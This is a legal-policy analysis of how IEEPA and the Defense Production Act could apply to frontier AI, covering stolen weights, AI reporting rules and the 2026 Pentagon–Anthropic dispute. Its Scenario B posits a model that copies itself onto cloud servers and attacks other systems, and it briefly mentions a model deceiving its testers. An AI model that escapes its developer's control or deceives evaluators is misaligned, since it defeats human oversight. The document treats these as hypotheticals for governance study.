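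The order leaves most of the important decisions to the energy secretary. Covered entities include countries under a US arms embargo and companies they control, and the secretary can add others by finding, after consulting security officials, that an entity's conduct harms national security or foreign policy. The secretary also decides which risks are undue, which vendors to approve in advance and which safeguards would make a forbidden deal acceptable. The Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that the department was still gathering the industry's views two weeks after the order.

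An order on stolen frontier models could follow the same plan:

| Part of the order | Electricity grid | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Foreign supply of grid equipment is an unusual and extraordinary threat | Foreign theft and use of American model weights is an unusual and extraordinary threat |
| Prohibition | No buying, importing, transferring or installing risky foreign-made equipment | No acquiring, hosting, transferring or running of stolen weights |
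| Foreign interest | Any interest in the property, including through a supply contract | Any interest in the copied weights, the server rental or the payments |
| What is already in place | The secretary may order owners to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove equipment | The secretary may order cloud companies to isolate or delete copies |
| Exceptions | Approved vendors, licenses and negotiated safeguards | Licenses for the original developer and for government investigators |
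| Scope | Listed equipment; items with unrelated wider uses are outside | Models above a set level of training computation or tested ability |

The order's clause on installed equipment does not repeat the requirement of a foreign interest, but IEEPA still imposes it. A foreign manufacturer that received its last payment years ago may have no remaining interest in a transformer in Ohio. A utility that had to remove such equipment would have a serious argument that the order exceeds IEEPA's limits. An AI order that copied this clause to reach chips already in American data centers would be open to the same argument.

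Delegation also makes an order easier to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, applies to cabinet secretaries but not to presidents. In the TikTok cases, the courts reviewed the Commerce secretary's list and left Trump's declaration alone. A secretary who ordered cloud companies to delete a model would need to show why isolating it was not enough.

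### The earlier technology orders

Three earlier orders used IEEPA in a similar way, and each went further toward AI.

Executive Order 13873, issued in May 2019, declared the communications emergency that Trump later used against TikTok. The order covers technology supplied by companies controlled by "foreign adversaries" and lets the Commerce secretary prohibit particular transactions. The emergency was still in force in June 2026. The Commerce Department has since issued permanent rules under the order, and in 2024 it used them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. If the administration bans Chinese AI models, it could use this order without declaring a new emergency, though the TikTok rulings would be the first obstacle.

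Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office that term. The order relied on the 2015 cyber emergency and directed Commerce to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also allowed limits on accounts used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024, including a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models, but had not finalized them when Biden left office a year later. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The power to require identity checks remains because the cyber emergency is still in effect. Those checks would be useful in Scenario A if the thieves had rented their servers from an American company under a false name.

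In August 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14105 on investment in Chinese technology. The Treasury's rules under the order took effect in January 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and require investors to report others. The emergency declared in the order was in force in mid-2026, but the program no longer depends on it alone, because Congress included an outbound investment program in its annual defense act in December 2025.

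Legislation doesn't always replace emergency powers so quickly. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main law on exports of civilian technology with military uses, expired in August 2001. President Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the export rules in force, and Congress did not pass a full replacement until August 2018. For 17 years, ordinary export licensing depended on the annual renewal of an emergency based on an "unusual and extraordinary threat." Part of the threat Bush identified was foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology once the old law had lapsed. A president worried about American AI could use the same broad reading of a threat from abroad.

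### Scenario A: stolen weights

Scenario A comes closest to what Congress had in mind, because the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The president could freeze the American assets of the service, its front companies and anyone who helped it, and could bar Americans from hosting or trading the stolen model. Section 1708, which Congress added in 2014, specifically allows the president to block the property of foreign persons who commit economic or industrial espionage in cyberspace.

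Both TikTok judges held that section 1708 does not override the exception for informational materials. That should matter little for an asset freeze, which would only slightly affect the flow of information. A ban on transferring the weights is more open to challenge under the exception, but secret weights held by a spy service are very different from the widely circulated magazines it protects.

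Location is a bigger problem, since the weights are on rented servers abroad. If an American company owns the servers, the president can order it to switch them off. If a foreign company owns them, the president can only threaten to cut that company off from American banks, customers and suppliers. The threat may work on a large commercial host within hours, but it won't work on a data center that the foreign service runs itself.

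IEEPA also gives the president little power to lock down the American company's own data center, because the company owns the building, the computers and the original weights. The president could demand records about the theft and prohibit further transfers to the foreign service, but would need a different law to post guards or halt the company's other work.

Congress has considered a more specific power. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed letting the president use IEEPA to block the property of foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on American companies. The proposal would first give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the attackers, whereas the thieves in Scenario A need only days. Its definition also focuses on querying a model without permission in order to imitate it, so it may not cover an employee who copies the weights,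 which is the more damaging theft.

### Scenarios B and C: how far a foreign link stretches

Government lawyers could cite several possible foreign links for the self-copying model in Scenario B, but none is very strong.

The chips came from overseas, but the American companies bought them, and a manufacturer that has been paid in full normally keeps no interest in its product. The chips are also not the source of the danger unless someone has tampered with them. If foreign manufacture were enough to meet the foreign-source requirement, almost every computer in the United States would qualify, and the requirement would exclude little.

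Foreign investors are a more promising link to property. Leading AI companies have foreign investors, such as MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that has invested in OpenAI. A foreign shareholder clearly has an interest in its shares, so the president could freeze or restrict them. But freezing a minority stake in the developer would not stop the model, because the shareholder does not own the company's servers and Treasury normally treats a company as blocked only when blocked persons own at least half of it. TikTok was an easier case because a Chinese company owned it outright.

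Foreign staff are an even weaker basis for using the Act. An engineer from Canada or India may own stock options, but the company owns the code the engineer writes. An employee's nationality might matter if the employee were working for a foreign government, but nobody in Scenario B is. Foreign customers' contracts give them an interest in the company's services, and a president could suspend those contracts, but the model in Scenario B is used only internally and has no customers.

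The most creative argument would borrow from Bush's 2001 declaration. The president could find that foreign governments might capture or exploit the escaped model, which would make their access to it the threat. This finding could justify forbidding the model's transfer abroad. Using it to switch off machines that Americans own would be much harder, because the property clause would still require a foreign interest in them, however broadly the president defined the threat.

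A court might not rule in time. The first TikTok ruling came nine days after the company sued, and TikTok had a deadline that left it time to sue. Two cloud companies that received an emergency order over a weekend would probably shut the model down before their lawyers had studied the statute, because disobeying would carry prison terms and complying would bring legal protection. The order could therefore work even if it was unlawful. That may help a president facing a real loss of control, but it would also let a president who had misread an ordinary software fault get the model shut down.

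Scenario C is harder to fit under the Act, and the president has less excuse for improvising. The company achieved its tenfold research speedup in the United States, with its own staff and computers. Rival countries' progress in AI is a foreign threat, as Biden determined in 2023, but it is a reason to restrict dealings with those countries. A president who cited it to stop an American company's training run would be holding back one of those countries' competitors.

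Foreign customers and investors would give the president some leverage under IEEPA in Scenario C. An order could keep the new model from foreign users or prevent a foreign fund from buying a larger share of the company. Neither step would pause the training. IEEPA also would not give the Defense Department priority access, since a sale from an American company to the American government involves no foreign property. The president would use the Defense Production Act for that.

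## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order to report on AI training

The Defense Production Act applies to American companies even when nothing foreign is involved. Congress passed it in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, so that the government could get weapons and materials from private industry quickly. Presidents have since used it for vaccines, clean energy and natural gas, and in 2023 to get information about AI.

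The president can use the Defense Production Act's most forceful powers without a national emergency. The president has to judge that an order would promote the "national defense," which Congress has defined broadly enough to cover a good deal of civilian life.

### Titles I, III and VII

The original act had seven titles, and Titles I, III and VII are still in use. Several others lapsed long ago, including one that let the president requisition property.

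Title I contains the priorities and allocations authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company accept a government contract it can perform and put that contract ahead of its other work. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities," deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Congress added services to that list in 1991, which matters for AI because cloud companies mostly sell computing time. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic.

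To take either step, the president only has to consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The same section requires agencies to write rules for using the power in "both emergency and nonemergency conditions," so Congress expected presidents to use it without declaring an emergency.

Trump's Covid-19 orders show the difference. On March 18, 2020, he put medical supplies under Title I. That order mentions the national emergency he had declared five days earlier but does not cite the National Emergencies Act as a source of authority. His March 27 order does cite it, because he was using the emergency to waive several of Title III's conditions.

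A president must meet a stricter test to control how a material reaches ordinary buyers. In 1953 Congress ended general control of the civilian market and allowed it only in special cases. The president must now find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship." Trump made both findings for protective equipment and ventilators in his March 18 order.

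If the Defense Department wanted the next 10,000 AI chips from a manufacturer, the basic judgment about national defense would be enough. If the president wanted to divide the manufacturer's whole output among hospitals, banks and AI companies, the extra findings would also be required. Computing time is harder to classify, because the extra findings are required only for the distribution of a "material." The act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, so a cloud company could argue that the requirement covers its chip rentals too.

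Title III lets the president expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to purchase and subsidies. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). For purchases and subsidies, the president must first determine that certain conditions exist, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million on any one shortfall. The president can waive both requirements during a declared emergency, or without one by determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense.

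In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III, which could make the department its largest shareholder. The act doesn't expressly mention buying shares. If the purchase is lawful, a president could presumably offer to buy part of an AI company in the same way, though the company could refuse.

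Title VII contains the definitions and three other provisions that matter for AI. Section 705 lets the president demand information and inspect records and premises. Section 707 protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. Section 708 lets competitors coordinate under government supervision.

### How "national defense" grew

The act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity." Congress added some emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003.

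AI isn't on the list, but a president could bring it under the act in several ways. The armed forces and their suppliers use AI models. The act also defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. A large data center could qualify. Hospitals and power companies certainly do, so a model that attacks them threatens critical infrastructure.

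Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." Congress did some of that expanding itself. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (October 2026) reported that the latest money under the act was going to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. It is fair to doubt whether the pipeline will help defend the country, but the statute names energy production, and it would take a longer argument to justify using the act for AI.

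### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of very large computing clusters. Until the department set its own technical conditions, three thresholds applied:

- **General models:** more than 10²⁶ operations used in training. An operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication.
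- **Biological models:** more than 10²³ operations, if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, from machines in one data center connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient, so a month is more realistic. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were among the best available in 2023. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a much smaller model might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

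Developers had to report training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and who held the model weights, and how they secured them. They had to share the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate searches for dangerous abilities and flaws, and describe what they had done about the problems. Cluster owners had to report where their machines were and how much computing power they had.

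The 2023 order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. Until the government issued testing guidance, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had chosen to run, so a company that ran few tests would have had little to report.

Biden imposed these duties under the DPA, without declaring an emergency. The order said they were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The power to demand the reports came from section 705 of the act, which covers any information "necessary or appropriate," in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the act. Only the part of the order's section 4.2 on foreign cloud customers relied on IEEPA and the cyber emergency.

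The Commerce Department began collecting information from developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on qualifying activities planned for the next six months. The proposal raised the networking speed threshold for reporting clusters to 300 gigabits per second, and the department expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

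Revoking the order did not change section 705, so another president could require the reports again with a new order while that section is in force. A new order would benefit from a better threshold than the 2023 order's 10²⁶ operations. Regulators like to use computing power because it is easy to measure before training starts, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A company could therefore stay under the threshold and still build one of the most dangerous models in the world.

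### Could the president demand these reports?

No court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked it. Critics of stretching the DPA this way include free-market groups such as the Mercatus Center and the National Taxpayers Union.

The critics' best argument comes from the text of section 705, which lets the president demand information for administering the DPA. The DPA is about getting industry to produce and supply things, and it contains no program for making AI models safe. A report that a model tried to deceive its testers doesn't obviously help an official place a contract or make a loan. On this view, Biden used a power to survey industry as a substitute for an AI safety law that Congress had not passed. His reasoning might also let a president demand safety tests from every carmaker because the military uses cars.

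Critics could also invoke the major questions doctrine, the judicial rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of great economic or political significance. That objection would be stronger against an order halting AI development than against a requirement that 15 companies report quarterly.

Defenders of the order can point out that section 705 leaves the judgment to the president and expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has used it for such surveys for decades. The government also has a practical reason to ask about safety. Before it buys a model for military use, or pays for more computing capacity to run it, it should know whether the model is reliable and whether a foreign government could steal it.

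The defenders have the stronger case for requiring companies to report their large computing clusters and how they secure model weights, which is ordinary industrial surveying. Red-team results are a closer question, though a military buyer has good reason to want them. The defenders' argument is weakest when a developer sells nothing to the government or its suppliers. The general complaint that the DPA distorts markets has little force against a reporting duty, which doesn't redirect goods or money.

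Before using Section 705, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no government agency already has adequate data. They must keep most of what they collect confidential. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000, so an executive would worry more about the possible year in prison.

### Voluntary agreements and a joint pause

An AI company that thinks development is moving too fast can stop training, but its rivals may keep going. If the leading companies agreed to stop, they would risk an antitrust case, because antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give them a defense.

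Before officials can consult companies about a voluntary agreement and more detailed plans for carrying it out, the president must find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to its preparedness programs, according to the U.S. Code. Companies that take part get a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, provided the government has authorized and "actively supervised" it. The company must prove that it meets the conditions, according to amendments to section 708 published by the U.S. House of Representatives. It loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

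Before 2009, the law tied these agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding "productive capacity and supply," according to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. A joint pause would have fit that language poorly, because a pause restricts supply. In 2009, Congress replaced the language with "national defense."

Under the current wording, a president could find that untested frontier models threaten critical infrastructure and that a pause for testing would help protect it. Congress removed the production requirement from the section's text, which counts for more than its heading. Opponents would answer that the heading still refers to expanding production and that the whole act exists to increase industrial output. A pause with a specific defense purpose probably qualifies, but a general agreement to slow down because AI is moving fast would be much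 easier to challenge.

The attorney general would also have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials would therefore need to explain why the companies couldn't just share test results, or delay only the riskiest training runs, while competing as usual on everything else.

This procedure takes time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) examined the antitrust side of the section's use during the pandemic. Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, and the main agreement, on making and distributing medical supplies, took effect nearly five months later, on August 17, even though the companies mostly wanted to help. AI companies could go faster if the government drafted an agreement in advance and left only the final approvals for a crisis.

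Any company could refuse to join, and the agreement would not bind a Chinese developer. A pause might also break contracts to deliver new models. Section 708 offers a defense to breach-of-contract claims, but only for action taken "during an emergency," so companies might ask the president to declare one even though the agreement itself doesn't require it.

### Why the act was still in force in October

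Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has extended it at least 53 times since 1950. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record, changed the date to December 11. H.R. 6500 began as a bill on duty-free trade with Africa, and the Senate replaced its text with stopgap spending and extensions. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the administration could still direct DPA money to the gas pipeline in October.

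APPA, a trade association for public power utilities, points out that the new deadline falls a week before Congress's scheduled adjournment. By early December, Congress appeared not to have passed another extension.

If the act lapses, the president will lose the Title I powers over AI companies, the Title III funding powers and the power to demand information. Voluntary agreements under section 708 and the liability shield in section 707 will survive, because the expiry clause exempts both sections. A separate 1975 law preserves the power to allocate materials and services to maximize domestic energy supplies.

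The Defense Production Act expired in October 1990, while American forces were gathering in the Gulf, and was not renewed for about ten months. Congress made its 1991 renewal effective from October 20, 1990, to cover the gap. The act expired again in October 2025, for about a month. Backdating a renewal can fix the legal position afterward, but it would not help officials who needed answers from an AI company during the lapse.

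### What H.R. 7688 would change

A longer extension is part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion in the Senate. These are the changes most relevant to AI:

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Putting government orders first | President deems it "necessary or appropriate" for national defense | President deems it "necessary" |
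| Controlling civilian distribution of a material | Findings on scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster or a public health emergency; one-year limit, with an extension of up to 180 days |
| Title III purchases and subsidies | President decides, and can waive conditions in an emergency | A member of an interagency committee decides; no emergency waiver |
| Demanding information | "Necessary or appropriate," in the president's discretion; maximum fine $10,000 | "Necessary"; maximum fine $100,000; no sensitive personal information |
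| Expiry of most powers | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill's emergency condition as covering Title I's priorities power generally, so that a president could use that power only in a declared emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill attaches the condition only to the subsection on civilian distribution, not to the basic power to put government orders first. The president could therefore still make an AI company give priority to a Pentagon contract without declaring anything. If Congress wants the wider limit, it should attach the condition to the basic power as well.

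Even the wider limit might not restrain a president much, since a president could declare an emergency and issue the Title I order the same day. But the bill requires the president to use the power "to address" the emergency, so an old emergency over Iran wouldn't justify dividing up the supply of AI chips, although the cyber emergency might. Requiring an emergency could also encourage presidents to declare more of them.

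The changes to Title III would matter more, because they would abolish the waiver that Trump obtained through his energy emergency. They would also move many funding decisions from the president to other officials. Those officials would hardly be independent of him, since the committee's executive director would be the head of the White House budget office.

The bill's most important change for AI reporting would be to delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705. A president who revived Biden's rule would then have to defend each question as necessary to the act, and requiring red-team results would be harder to justify than it was in 2023. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI but could only analyze and report.

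### Scenarios B and C: what the government could learn

In Scenario B, a model has copied itself onto machines at two American cloud providers. Section 705 doesn't require a foreign link, as IEEPA does, so officials could use it to demand logs from the developer and both cloud companies, question engineers under oath and inspect the premises. Attacks on other companies' systems connect the inquiry to critical infrastructure, but officials would still have to tie the inquiry to something the act lets them do, such as directing scarce computing equipment to the victims.

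Biden's reporting system would have helped only a little. The government might already have known which clusters could run the model, where they were and how the developer protected the weights. But neither the order nor the proposed rule had a category for urgent incidents, and a quarterly report could have arrived months after the model escaped.

A direct demand for information would be faster if the company cooperated. The developer's executives think they have contained the problem, so they might send the demand to their lawyers and answer on Tuesday. The government could ask a court to enforce the demand, but that would also take time. Section 705 does not empower the government to switch anything off, so the model would still be running even if the company answered fully.

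The reporting power is more useful in Scenario C, where a company says its model has sped up its AI research tenfold and the president has a few weeks to respond. The Defense Department wants to buy access, which gives the government an obvious reason to ask what the model can do. Officials could demand the internal tests behind the tenfold figure, the computing records, and the comparison with the previous model. They could also interview the researchers separately and compare their accounts.

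A rule with a fixed computing threshold might not cover this company, because a model can speed up research without an unusually large training run. An order naming the company and the information it must report would avoid that problem.

Section 705 may not authorize testing by the outside evaluators. It clearly covers existing test results and allows officials to inspect "premises or property," but nobody has established whether inspecting a model includes running new experiments on it. The company has offered to sell access on its usual terms, so the government could buy enough access to do the testing.

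## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply its AI model, Claude, without two limits on how the military could use it. With AI companies, President Biden had used the act only to ask for information. Controlling what a company sells and on what terms would require the much stronger powers in Title I of the act. Hegseth never issued an order, so no court has had to decide whether he had the authority to issue one.

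### From the January memorandum to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a weapon by itself.

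The fullest account of what happened next is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

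Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have resolved his objection. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

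Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto." He said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor that can withhold or condition access to critical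 technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

The government's concern is reasonable. A commander can't call a software company during an operation, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. This is a good reason to buy from another company, which the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to force a sale, especially since the department had originally accepted both limits.

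Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

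Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On Friday at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

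Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, argue that the two threats contradict each other. The DPA threat assumed that the military needed Claude, while the designation treated Claude as a danger to the military. The positions are not quite incompatible, because a military can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. But the government also planned to keep using Claude for another six months, and the Wall Street Journal reported that US strikes in Iran relied on it hours after Trump announced the ban. The same official was prepared to make either finding about the same company within one week, which suggests that he had chosen the result first.

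### Priority access to the existing model

Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed the law the day after the ultimatum, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. He argues mainly that the government's power to compel Anthropic under the Act depends on what it demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he treats the government's arguments fairly.

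The mildest demand would require Anthropic to handle the government's requests before those of other customers, under the priorities power in section 4511(a) of Title 50. Agencies regularly use this power in defense procurement, including for software and IT services.

A Commerce Department rule, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), lets a company reject a rated order, meaning a government order with this legal priority, if the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment." The company may also reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Neither ground would help Anthropic against an agency that wanted its ordinary product and accepted its ordinary terms.

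But priority access would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the military already had access to Claude and Anthropic's ordinary terms for military work included both limits.

### The model without its contractual limits

Hegseth most likely wanted to change Anthropic's contract and leave Claude itself unchanged. His January memorandum had given officials 180 days to put the new clause into all the department's AI contracts, and Anthropic's two limits conflicted directly with that clause.

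The government could argue that dropping the limits would not change the product, since Claude would have the same weights and abilities. Anthropic later filed evidence in court that the limits on military use are purely contractual and that it has no technical means of enforcing them, which would support the government's argument. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of what it sells, and that it offers Claude to nobody without those limits. On that view, the government would be ordering something the company doesn't supply.

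The Commerce rule seems to favor Anthropic. Both limits had been in Anthropic's terms for the military from the beginning, so a buyer who rejected them would be rejecting regularly established terms. The government might reply that Anthropic had already relaxed several other restrictions for military customers, which makes its terms look negotiable. The government could also avoid the argument, because a supplier can reject an order on these grounds only if the Commerce Department doesn't direct otherwise, and the commerce secretary also reports to the president.

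The government's other route is the allocation power, which the president can use "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Read literally, that language could let him require Anthropic to drop its limits. Rozenshtein draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War. During that war, the government used it to ration metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Baker suspects that executive branch lawyers slip such broad language into bills "when no one is watching."

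Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

Removing Anthropic's usage terms would probably exceed the president's allocation power under the Defense Production Act, though not by much. Rationing determines who gets a scarce product, but the department already had Claude and the dispute was about how it could use it. A judge might read the Act's word "conditions" as covering only the kind that go with rationing, such as a rule that a factory may use its share of copper only for shells. No president appears to have used the power to strip a seller's terms from a product the government already had, and that would count against the government under the major questions doctrine.

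### A retrained model

Claude would still refuse some requests without the contract's limits. Anthropic trains the model to follow written principles that it calls a constitution, and has made it refuse certain tasks, such as helping to build biological weapons. A more aggressive order could require Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its safety restrictions.

Anthropic's case would be strongest against an order to retrain Claude. The Commerce rule lets companies reject orders for items they don't supply, and a retrained Claude would be a new product in a fairly literal sense. According to evidence accepted by the Northern District of California, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

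The statute is less clear. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. He thinks that if Congress intended this, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law."

The government has two replies. First, the act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as development. Second, Anthropic already makes special models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so the government could argue that adapting a model to an agency's needs is a service the company performs. The second reply is more persuasive because it addresses the Commerce rule directly. Still, adapting a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests is very different from removing its safety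 training.

The government later told Lin that its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an updated model. If officials believed that, they had little reason to force an angry company to train a new model for them.

The closest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. Apple's engineers would have had to build a tool to defeat a protection Apple had designed, much as Anthropic's would have to undo their own safety training. In one of the Apple cases, a magistrate judge in New York rejected the request, writing that the government was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose ..."

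The analogy fails in an important respect, because the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than the FBI did against Apple. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts fill procedural gaps but gives the government no substantive power to make a company produce anything. The DPA gives the president that kind of power, and Anthropic would have to argue that it covers only products a company already makes. Anthropic could also receive a Title I order before any judge had seen it, whereas the FBI needed a judge's order to compel Apple.

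Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment objection, because the government generally can't make people express views they reject. If training decisions are editorial choices, an order to train away Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would make Anthropic express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

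Amodei has described the training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality," which makes the training sound expressive. But a model that sorts drone footage is performing a task, and few people would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinion. The objection is stronger when a model writes or gives advice. It would be weak against an order that only removed the contractual limits, because Claude would give the same answers as before.

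### Obeying first and suing later

Disobeying an order under the DPA is a crime, so Bullock expects that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The act also protects companies from liability for complying, which removes another reason to resist. But even a ruling within days could not undo what the military had already done with the model.

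Under these conditions, officials can pressure a company by threatening to use a power they may not have. Baker writes that the "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a company to agree without anyone invoking the law. The uncertainty about Title I makes the threat more useful, because the company's lawyers can't promise its board that the company would win in court.

The DPA threat did not work on Anthropic. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum, so their agreement doesn't show that the threat influenced them. OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after Hegseth's designation and said it had red lines very similar to Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein note some debate about how much those protections add to existing law and department policy, which the government can change.

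Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic is better evidence that an unlawful order can work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But 27 days passed between Hegseth's post and Lin's injunction on March 26. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and defense contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

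The ban could have done far more damage if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's words literally. Both are major Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic would have lost the computing power they supply, which it needs to operate.

### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

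| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Warning to the company | The statute doesn't require one | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency head can delay for urgent security reasons |
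| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, so a company does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms.

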